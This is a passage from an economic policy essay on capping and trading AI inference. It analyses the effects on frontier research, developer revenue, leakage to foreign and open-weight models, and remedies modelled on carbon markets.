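A company that can recognise a harmful request well enough to charge extra for it can usually refuse it. The same problem arose with spam. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed rescuing the 1992 idea by requiring the laborious calculation only for emails that a spam filter had flagged. This would spare most legitimate senders, but the filter could block the flagged emails instead. Similarly, a company that notices a customer's 500th attempt to get past its safeguards can close the account rather than charge more.

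When a filter is unsure which requests are abusive, a surcharge on the ones it flags works only if the abusers value the answer least, as spammers do. Suppose it flags 1,000 requests, of which ten come from criminals and 990 from students and researchers. An answer is worth $5,000 to each criminal and $20 to each innocent user. A $100 surcharge drives away all 990 innocent users and none of the criminals. Refusing all 1,000 requests would be no worse for the innocent users and would stop the criminals.

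Identity checks are often a better way to handle doubtful requests than higher prices. A security researcher and a thief may ask a model to find the same flaw, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the agents that exploit flaws can also help fix them. A company could refuse such requests from anonymous users and answer them for verified researchers at the normal price. Some thieves would still get through, but they would need a convincing false identity as well as money.

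Weights make more sense for harms that don't come from any particular request. When an agent takes over part of an accountant's work, nobody has asked it to do anything wrong, so it has no reason to refuse. If Calero's assumption about capable models is right, a higher weight for those models would slow the displacement of workers while leaving weaker tools cheap. A tax could do this too, without making the charge rise and fall with the price of allowances.

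Weights for safeguards could also encourage companies to get better at refusing harmful requests. A law can fine companies that miss a minimum standard, but a company that already meets the standard has little to gain from doing more. The prospect of a lower weight would give it a reason to keep improving, if evaluators could measure the improvement.

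## What an inference cap does to frontier research

Bornstein and Bedi would cap inference "for consumer use" and leave development alone in order to protect research. But developers now do much of their research by running models, so the law would have to either cover that work or exempt it. An exemption could increase research, because researchers could take over the chips that the cap stops customers from using.

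### Research that runs on inference

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the best ones more likely. Producing the attempts, known as rollouts, is inference, and adjusting the parameters is training. By the rules of thumb in the first section, producing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. Rollouts therefore make up a quarter of the total FLOP if the developer trains the model on every token.

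Rollouts can take up a much larger share of the chips' time than of the FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in the earlier rounds of training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, because it involves so much inference. If rollouts used a quarter of the FLOP in reinforcement learning and ran at 5% of peak, while updates to the model's weights ran at 30%, rollouts would take two-thirds of the time. A cap on all inference would then cover a quarter of reinforcement learning if the regulator counted FLOP and two-thirds if it counted chip-hours.

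Developers also use inference to write training data, to test new models on large sets of questions, and to run agents that write code and monitor experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide their compute among such activities. In their made-up example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable and 4% to other research. Customers get 21%, including 2% whose results the company later trains on. Another 4% runs classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, and 7% sits idle.

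Some work is hard to classify. Calero suggests counting compute as R&D if the company controls it and its outputs benefit R&D in some way. Generating synthetic data would count, and so would buying it from another company, but using a model for the company's bookkeeping normally wouldn't. A customer's conversation that later becomes training data is both customer use and R&D.

### How much compute research takes

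In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference for customers in the first three quarters of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half. Inference for customers therefore made up 40% of the compute spending at Anthropic, 21% at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai. Epoch AI also cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024.

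None of these figures shows how much of the R&D was inference. Nor does the roughly 10% that went to OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, because the other 90% wasn't all inference, and Calero warns that the ratio may change. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 20% of its compute for synthetic data, 5 to 10% for running AI systems that do research, 35% for those systems' experiments, and about 20% each for training runs and customers. On that forecast, the company would run more inference for its own research than for its customers, even without counting rollouts.

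The best current evidence on research agents comes from OpenAI. In October, at the prices outside customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration*, published in November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that agents did 5.7 working days of work per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Emberson describes the recent growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

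These figures imply an average of at least $3,260 a day per researcher, since a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more and another four-tenths used at least $2,400. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented number), their agent use would come to $2.4 billion a year. That is about 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The true share of compute would be smaller, because customers' prices include OpenAI's profit margin. But if use kept doubling every month, 5% would become 80% in four months, so either growth will slow or OpenAI will have to move chips to agents from other uses.

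Agents still do only part of the research. OpenAI estimates that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. TechRadar lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infobae reports that people came up with all the central ideas that the pre-training researchers named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of those researchers had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

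### Where the law could draw the line

A cap could cover all inference, only external inference, or external inference plus a developer's internal inference above a threshold. In the table, universities running models on their own chips are assumed to be too small for the scheme to cover.

| What needs allowances | Academic research | Safety research | Research on more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
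| All inference | Pays more when it uses commercial models | Pays, inside and outside developers | Rollouts, synthetic data and agents need allowances; other training doesn't |
| External inference only | Pays more when it uses commercial models | Outside testers pay; developers' own teams don't | Developers with their own models are exempt; startups that rent models pay |
| External inference, and internal inference above a threshold | Pays more when it uses commercial models | Outside testers pay; teams at large developers pay unless the law exempts them | Large developers pay for use above the threshold |

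Under a cap on all inference, researchers and customers would compete for the same allowances, and the researchers might win. A reinforcement-learning run on the 500-billion-parameter model from earlier might use a million tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. The rollouts would need 640 allowances, which would cost $640,000 at $1,000 each. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions on R&D, and it could divert the allowances from its free chatbot.

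In a survey at OpenAI, the median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's headcount. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents like the tools, but the compute answer allows a rough estimate of how much losing the agents would slow research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. If losing the agents slows research as much as losing 30% of compute, research would run at √0.7, or about 84%, of its former pace.

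A price on all inference would also steer researchers towards methods that use less of it. A developer could do less reinforcement learning and instead train a larger model on more text, which would need no allowances. Developers can't replace evaluations in this way, because they have to run a model to find out what it does. Evaluations also bring in no revenue, so a company short of allowances might cut any that the law didn't require.

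A cap that covers only external inference doesn't limit the developer's own evaluations, agents and rollouts. But researchers at universities and independent safety organisations who test a commercial model are customers, so the cap applies to their use. A study that put 10,000 questions to the model ten times each, with 5,000 tokens per answer, would use half an allowance, or $500 at the price above. Most university departments could afford that, but it would be harder if the price rose a hundredfold.

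A rule intended to protect leading research would put startups at a bigger disadvantage against companies that already have leading models. OpenAI's researchers could use their agents without allowances, while researchers at a startup that rented the same agents would need allowances. If allowances raised prices by a quarter, a startup researcher who used agents as much as the median OpenAI researcher would pay another $600 a day.

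The law should exempt classifiers that detect misuse from needing allowances. In Dean and Larsen's example, these classifiers use 4 units of compute for every 21 that serve customers. If they needed allowances, a company could serve 19% more customers by switching them off. Auditors should check that companies don't label ordinary inference as monitoring.

Covering internal inference above a threshold would narrow the gap between large and small developers. If the first 100,000 units a year were exempt, a small laboratory would stay below the threshold, while a large one would need allowances for everything above it. The threshold would have to change often, because a company whose use doubled every month would go from an eighth of the threshold to all of it in three months. Calero notes that rules for individual companies give them a reason to split up, so the regulator would have to count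 the use of related companies together. Calero also warns that limits which bind only the leading developers help the others catch up, which makes some risks worse.

The threshold wouldn't distinguish safety research from other research, but a publication requirement could. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety and to publish the code and results of that work. If the same publication requirement applied to exempt compute, a company that used it to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid working on the newest models if they had to publish code that revealed how those models worked. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions and would start with a small minimum share, such as 5%, so that mistakes did little damage.

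### Where the freed chips go

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 60 for customers and 40 for R&D. A cap on external inference limits it to 45 units for customers, which frees 15. If the developer moves all 15 to R&D, its R&D capacity grows from 40 to 55 units, or by 37.5%. On Gan's square-root assumption, research would go about 17% faster, so a year's research would take a little over ten months.

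Developers seem able to move chips between uses this way. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so its researchers could presumably use more. But it warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with unsuitable leased equipment.

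OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to this experiment when it confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems on 7 August 2026, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of reinforcement learning chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report that preceded the November one. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of compute, researchers will find other uses for it.

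That is good evidence that researchers don't leave chips idle for long, but it covers one company for one week, and the chips only moved between research projects. Under a cap, they would have to move from customers to research. If 85% of the 15 freed units did so, R&D would still grow by 32%. Clusters built to serve customers may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs, but they should be well suited to rollouts, synthetic data and agents, because that work is also inference and can run as many separate copies of a model. That kind of research would be the easiest to expand.

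The effect could be much larger when a company's computing power is growing. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the developer in the example grew from 100 to 400 units in a year and kept the same split, 160 units would go to R&D. If the government instead froze customers' use at 60 units, up to 340 would be available for R&D, more than twice as many.

But a developer might not want all of those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. During a lease, the developer owes the rent either way, so it will give the chips to researchers even if the extra experiments are only moderately useful. When the lease ends, it will renew only if research on those chips is worth the rent. It might also sublet the chips. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000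 H100s.

An industry-wide cap would leave every covered company with spare chips, so the price of renting chips would probably fall. That would help universities and small laboratories that run experiments on rented chips, and a biologist training a model of proteins might benefit. But commercial models would become more expensive, which would hurt researchers who study them, such as a linguist studying Claude.

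### What happens to the money

A cap could slow research by reducing what companies earn from customers, but it could also increase those earnings. If companies may sell only three-quarters as much inference, customers bid up the price. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If it is constant,

revenue after / revenue before = (sales after / sales before)^(1 − 1/ε)

With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, cutting sales by a quarter raises revenue by a third, because customers need the service and pay 78% more per unit. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 15% and revenue falls by 13%. A single company that cut its sales would usually lose customers to its rivals, but a cap limits all the companies at once, so it can raise prices as a cartel would.

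Whether the companies keep the extra money depends on how the government hands out allowances. In the table, the developer sells 60 units at a price of 1 before the cap and 45 units at a higher price afterwards. Serving each unit costs a third of the pre-cap price, in line with Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026. If allowances are free, the developer gets a fixed number that exactly covers the 45 units. If they are auctioned, companies bid the price of an allowance up to the full increase in the price of inference.

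| | No cap | Cap, elasticity 0.5 | Cap, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| Revenue | 60 | 80 | 52 |
| Left for research and profit, free allowances | 40 | 65 | 37 |
| Left for research and profit, auctioned allowances | 40 | 30 | 30 |

If the government auctions the allowances, the developer has a quarter less to spend regardless of the elasticity, because the government collects the increase in price. More competitive bidding could leave the developer with even less. If the government gives the allowances away, the same cap could leave the developer with 63% more than before or 8% less.

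Good measurements of the elasticity are scarce. If it is 1.1, close to the preliminary short-run estimate cited earlier, revenue would fall by about 3%, but the developer would save the cost of serving 15 units. If it received its allowances for free, it would have about 43 left for research and profit, 9% more than without the cap. A higher long-run elasticity could eliminate that gain.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, business users' weekly requests to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while their requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Use grew because the models improved and people found more to do with them, so these figures don't show how many requests a higher price would have prevented. Departments where a new model made bigger gains on work tasks tended to increase their use of the most advanced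 models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34.

Growth in demand would, however, increase the revenue lost to the cap. With an elasticity of 2, if customers wanted twice as much inference at every price, the developer's revenue would rise from 52 to 73 under the cap and from 60 to 120 without it. Research budgets could therefore keep growing under a cap and still be much smaller than they would have been without one.

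### When research speeds up and when it runs short

An inference cap can speed up research at first by freeing chips, then slow it down later by reducing the developer's revenue. In the example, research goes 17% faster as soon as the 15 units move from inference to research. Suppose the government auctions the allowances and the developer pays for all its research from sales. When its leases come up for renewal, it has a quarter less to spend. If it cuts R&D in proportion, from the original 40 units to 30, research goes 13% slower than before the cap, and a government that judged the scheme by its first year would have missed this slowdown.

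With free allowances and an elasticity near one, the developer has more chips and slightly more money. Bornstein and Bedi propose something close to this, since they would exempt development and give allowances away, but their formula would free chips only if the total were fixed. With a fixed total, their scheme would probably speed up research at the largest developers. That may please someone who cares mainly about electricity, but it would be a serious defect for someone who wanted a cap to slow the arrival of more dangerous models.

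Investors could change the result in either case. OpenAI needed their money for research in 2025, so it would suffer if an auctioned cap deterred them. Anthropic depends more on current sales, and its compute has grown closely in line with them. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it then reportedly raised its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion. A developer owned by a rich company, as Google DeepMind is, could continue its research through several bad years.

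A cap would also change what researchers work on. A developer can often make a small model as good as a larger one by training it for longer. Suppose a 250-billion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens matches a 500-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵, but each answer takes half as much computation. If the developer ran a million units of inference a year on the larger model, switching would save it 500,000 allowances a year, worth $500 million. The extra training would cost about $75 million at the rent used earlier, if the chips reached 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. Companies already do this to save on chips, and the allowance price would give them another reason to shift compute from inference to training.

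The researchers most likely to run short of inference are those who must buy access to someone else's model, especially outside safety testers and startups without investors. A government could give the testers free allowances. Helping the startups is harder, because every company that uses AI could describe some of its work as research.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of an external cap. If automated AI research became too dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. They also want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. An external cap slows that spread first, and it frees chips for research regardless of how risky the research is.

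The government could require companies to use the freed chips for safety research. Gan models something similar over an 18-month period in which AI surpasses the top human experts. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received, and the developer uses the compute for safety research, mostly early in the period. Research on more capable models continues at full speed. The probability of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 75% to 51% in the main scenario, and from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, not as forecasts, and they depend on safety research being as productive as the model supposes.

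Whether customers should give up compute depends on how much of it they have. In Gan's model, once research on more capable models uses more than 64% of the total, cutting that research hurts customers less than taking compute from them directly. Gan argues that Anthropic is past this point because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users. Without them, it could be as low as 66%, and that still includes safety research and office work. Anthropic's accounts are therefore not detailed enough to show whether its research on more capable models uses more than 64%.

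## Users and providers outside the cap

A cap that makes AI more expensive gives customers a reason to get it from somewhere the law doesn't reach. Economists call this *leakage*, and measure it as

leakage rate = rise in uncovered inference / fall in covered inference

counting only the changes that the cap causes. If covered companies run 2 million units less and everyone else runs 500,000 more, the rate is 25% and the world runs only 1.5 million units less. Leakage has four channels. Providers can move abroad, customers can buy from foreign companies or run open-weight models on their own machines, and companies can stay below the size at which the law applies.

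### Moving the data centre

Distance would do little to prevent the relocation that Bornstein and Bedi fear. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request to a data centre 6,000 kilometres away spends about 60 milliseconds travelling there and back. By comparison, generating a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds. A user might notice the added delay when talking to a voice assistant, but not when waiting for a report.

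Electricity is a bigger obstacle. According to The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, a new data centre waits an average of two years for a grid connection in America, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. A nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. Some customers also need to keep sensitive data in their own country.

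A company that already has data centres at home and abroad can avoid the wait. If the cap exempts research, it can bring research home and send customers' requests to the chips abroad. Suppose it serves customers with 60 units of capacity at home and does research with 20 units abroad. It could swap 20 units of each and need a third fewer allowances without reducing its total inference. A law could prevent this by counting inference where the customer is instead of where the chips are.

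### Buying from a foreign company

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a leading model, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

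The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the model performs within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price, and argues that the shutdown sent users to Chinese developers. The institute doesn't say how many users moved, though, and a good new model at that price would have won customers anyway. The episode shows that substitutes exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would switch if prices rose by a tenth.

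Foreign companies may not have enough chips to take on many American customers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. If half of the American compute serves customers, an eighth of that work would fill every chip the Chinese labs have, assuming each task took the same amount of computation. The article also argues that revenue American labs lost in a slowdown wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs.

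### Running an open-weight model

Open-weight models are a more serious problem because customers can use them without buying from the company that made them. The best ones are mostly Chinese. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI finding reported by ChinaTalk, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. ChinaTalk would add two months because American labs hold back their best models, but customers can't buy those anyway. On some tasks there may be no gap. Within a day of its release in July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 took first place from Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

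*오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026), an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that Coinbase halved its AI costs by making two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and a Kimi model, the default for its engineers, and that Airbnb moved its customer service from GPT to Alibaba's Qwen. In early July, Chinese models accounted for 85% of use among the top ten models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

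Most of this use would still fall under a cap. OhmyNews notes that when people outside China call DeepSeek or GLM, the model usually runs on the servers of a company other than its developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American firms such as Together AI among the hosts. These hosts would owe allowances for running a Chinese model just as they would for an American one. OpenRouter's figures therefore show how willing developers are to change models, but they greatly overstate leakage.

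A law that applies only to companies selling inference would not cover a customer that runs a model on its own hardware, such as a bank doing so for its own staff. But the hardware can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the bank would need 35 of them just to store the model, at a cost of about $1 million. It could compress the model or choose a smaller one, and many open models run on a laptop, but the answers would usually be worse.

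The bank would also have to maintain the system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that open weights replace the provider's fees with the cost of computing, engineering and checking the results. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall than an expensive one. In return, the bank keeps its data on site and decides when to change versions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares these advantages with the updates and safeguards of a hosted service.

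### Staying small

A size threshold spares small companies the paperwork but gives larger ones a reason to appear small. If the threshold is 10,000 units a year, which is about $37 million of chip rent, a company that runs 40,000 could split into five subsidiaries of 8,000 each and owe nothing. The regulator can count related companies as one, as Calero suggests for limits on research.

A cap on inference works only if the law covers subsidiaries abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes how OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents for likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law on AI doesn't restrict their subsidiaries. An American company could similarly avoid the cap by having an office in Singapore buy inference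 for its staff in Chicago.

Independent companies are harder to deal with. A cloud company could rent chips to a thousand businesses, each running its own copy of an open-weight model and each below the threshold. Together they might run millions of units without anyone owing an allowance. Small operators usually pay more per unit than large ones, which limits this leakage, but a high allowance price would outweigh the difference. Nobody has measured how large the leakage would be.

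### How a price moves users

RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how these users, both people and organisations, choose between getting AI through governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it can't. The choice is driven by the channels' relative cost, which governments act to change. RAND distinguishes policies that steer users as intended from those that accomplish little and those that backfire by speeding up the uncontrolled spread of AI.

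RAND starts from policies meant to make monitored access more attractive than the alternative. An allowance price makes it less attractive, because the price applies to monitored services but not to private hardware. The table applies RAND's idea to allowances, using invented prices per million tokens. Both models in the table need the same computation per token as the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, so an allowance price of $1,000 adds $1 per million tokens. The closed model's price is five times the open model's, roughly the ratio for GLM 5.2.

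| | No cap | Allowance at $500 | Allowance at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | $10.00 | $10.50 | $11.00 |
| Open model from a host | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Open model on the user's own servers | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 |

At $500, nobody has a reason to move to private servers, though some people will use less AI. At $1,000, everyone who uses the hosted open model can save 20 cents by running it themselves, with no loss of quality.

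Users of the closed model mostly stay. Before the cap they paid $8 more than the cheapest alternative, and at $1,000 they pay $8.20 more, so only those who valued the better answers at between $8 and $8.20 leave. A uniform charge on computation therefore causes leakage mainly at the cheap end of the market.

Customers seem willing to pay a lot for the best models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) gives Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. This implies that customers pay about twelve times as much per unit of work for closed models, although part of the difference is that people who run open models privately pay no provider. The policy analyst Anton Leicht explains that some customers can't switch because a company competing with rivals, or defending itself against hackers, needs the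 best AI.

Calero concludes that open-weight models put an upper limit on any charge on deployment. In the table, the limit for users of the open model is $800 an allowance. If enough of them can move, the market price will not rise much above that, however far the government tightens the cap. The limit is higher for users who need a closed model, but they would also pay more under a charge that rises with capability, which Calero prefers. With a risk weight of 3 on the closed model and 1 on the open one, the closed model would cost $13, or $10.20 more than the private alternative. Calero adds that if open-weight models become good enough to replace workers, a deployment tax can't do much to stop them from being used that way.

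The limit will probably fall over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, so controls weaken even if policy stays the same. Raising the cost changes the decisions only of those who are close to switching, and their number grows each year. A halt to new open-weight releases would counteract this trend. R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its best models, and Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Existing copies would remain, but they would fall further behind newer models.

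An allowance price can also backfire in RAND's sense. Once a company has bought its own servers, another million tokens costs it only the electricity, about 10 cents. It may then run far more inference than it did when it paid $2 per million, in which case its leakage rate would exceed 100%. It also has little reason to switch back if allowances become cheap again. A six-month price spike could therefore cause leakage for as long as the servers last, which is another argument for a ceiling on the allowance price.

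### What carbon markets have measured

Economists have found little leakage in manufacturing from the European carbon market, although companies have warned about it since the market opened. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan compared trade flows across industries in 2019 and found no evidence that the market had shifted production abroad. In 2022 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied more than a thousand multinational companies, which could have moved emissions between their own factories, and reached the same result. However, both studies cover years when allowances were cheap and most manufacturers got them free, and moving a steelworks is slow and expensive.

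A buyer of inference, like a buyer of electricity, can switch suppliers without moving anything. In 2009 a group of states in the north-eastern United States began capping emissions from their power stations, while neighbouring states on the same grid did not. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that higher emissions from the neighbours' power stations offset roughly half of the reduction inside the scheme. Gas plants in states such as Pennsylvania ran more as coal plants inside the scheme ran less.

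An inference cap could leak even faster than a carbon cap on electricity, because a developer can switch models by editing a few lines of code, whereas power lines limit how much electricity can be imported. A shortage of chips outside the cap would limit leakage at first, but the studies of European factories should still not reassure a government much.

### Which harms follow the user

Inference causes the same job losses in the country wherever it runs. A bookkeeping agent replaces the same bookkeeper whether it runs at a licensed provider, in a data centre in Norway or on a computer in the office. A government that caps inference to protect jobs therefore gains nothing when the inference moves outside the cap.

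The effect on electricity demand depends on how inference moves outside the cap. If a provider moves abroad, it stops drawing on the local grid, which may satisfy residents who object to data centres. Total emissions could still rise if the new grid relies more on coal. If a user switches to private servers in the same country, the demand stays on the local grid and probably grows, because small installations tend to be less efficient.

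Misuse can become harder to stop when users run a model themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, such as monitoring use, limiting requests, updating safeguards and revoking access. Someone who downloads the weights avoids all of these controls and can remove the safeguards. Within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to remove its safeguards, according to R Street. Krikorian replies that the people whom critics of open models fear were never the labs' customers, so the labs couldn't have cut them off anyway. That is probably true of professional criminals, but a hosted service might have caught a fraud that an employee starts on the company's own server.

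When customers leave for providers outside the cap, the dangers of building stronger models mostly stay with the developers they left. These customers usually move to weaker models, while frontier research continues.

### Remedies

Regulators have traditionally given companies free allowances to discourage them from relocating, but a fixed allocation doesn't work by itself. A company that moved its inference abroad could sell all its allowances and use the money to help pay for the move. The European Union addresses this by cutting a factory's free allocation when its output falls substantially. An inference regulator could do the same, but that would reward companies for running more inference. Because free allowances don't keep prices down, they also don't stop customers from switching to providers outside the cap.

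The government could instead require foreign providers to surrender allowances for inference they sell to customers in the country. The European Union has something similar for goods. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. It is too early to tell how well the charge prevents leakage.

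California's rules for imported electricity are a closer precedent. Since 2013, companies that bring power into the state have had to surrender allowances for the emissions from generating it. If they can't identify the power station, California assumes 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about what a gas plant emits. An inference regulator could likewise assume that a foreign provider is running a large model if it won't disclose its FLOP per token. But California's importers can buy hydropower that would have been generated anyway and leave the coal power for other states. If the inference scheme rewarded clean energy, foreign providers could similarly assign their cleanest data centres to the capped country on paper.

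A charge on imports depends on where customers are, which is easier to establish than the nationality that Anthropic couldn't check. The European Union already uses the customer's location to collect value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services. Enforcing the charge against providers that refused to pay could be harder, but Astral Codex Ten observes that foreign companies generally comply when the United States tells them to block American users. Some people would get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, but most businesses wouldn't take the risk.

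Neither remedy covers private hardware, so a government worried about open-weight models would have to regulate chips or the services that distribute and host the models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that American law could apply to Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, as well as the big cloud companies. Cloud companies could owe allowances for any tenant below the threshold for an account with the regulator.

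For chips that customers buy outright, the government could collect the charge at the sale. An H100 running constantly at a tenth of its peak performs about 6.3 units of inference a year. At $1,000 a unit, the charge for five years would be about $31,000, roughly doubling the chip's price. In the table, the same charge would raise the cost of private servers from $2.80 to at least $3.80, making the hosted model, at $3, the cheaper option again. Researchers would need refunds, and so would providers that already surrender allowances.

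Consumer devices would remain outside the cap. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers linked together, and argues that nobody could do this secretly. This argument is weaker for inference, because a small model can run on a single laptop. Plan A proposes considering cap-and-trade for ordinary consumer chips if their production were on track to roughly double, unless manufacturers redesigned them so that they couldn't train AI. The redesigned chips might still be able to run AI models.

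Countries can reduce the incentive for providers to move abroad by linking their allowance markets. The price then becomes the same in both markets, so companies can't save on allowances by moving between them. California and Quebec have accepted each other's carbon allowances since 2014, and the European Union and Switzerland since 2020. America and China are far ahead of other countries in building data centres, so an agreement between those two would cover most of the places a provider could go.

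Each country would have to show that it was enforcing the cap at home. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models restraint between states racing to build very advanced AI, concludes that a state can't prove its compliance if it can't monitor its own industry. RAND recommends registers of computing power and audits of facilities. A linked inference market would need these even more. If one country undercounted its companies' inference, those companies would have spare allowances to sell, and buyers could use them to run more inference in the country that counted properly.

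## How limits on development compare

An inference cap restricts the people who use AI and leaves developers free to build stronger models. Most rival proposals instead restrict training or research and let people keep using existing models.

### Stopping large training runs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to the science magazine Nautilus, but no leading company stopped. The letter's limit would also have been hard to apply, because nobody knows how powerful a model is until it has been trained.

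Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that limits training runs by their number of operations, which an inspector can count. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but neither for smaller runs. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The invented 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took thirty times the limit.

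Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost seven years to reach 10²⁴.

A limit on FLOP loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore train a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. For this reason they would also ban research on more capable general-purpose AI, and research that would make cheating easier. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or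 tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

People could also keep using existing models, but only if the halt came early enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, inspectors have to monitor inference too, either to detect banned work or to check that chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues say the same of AI that can do a large part of AI research. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive, so a treaty signed now might have to require inference monitoring from the start.

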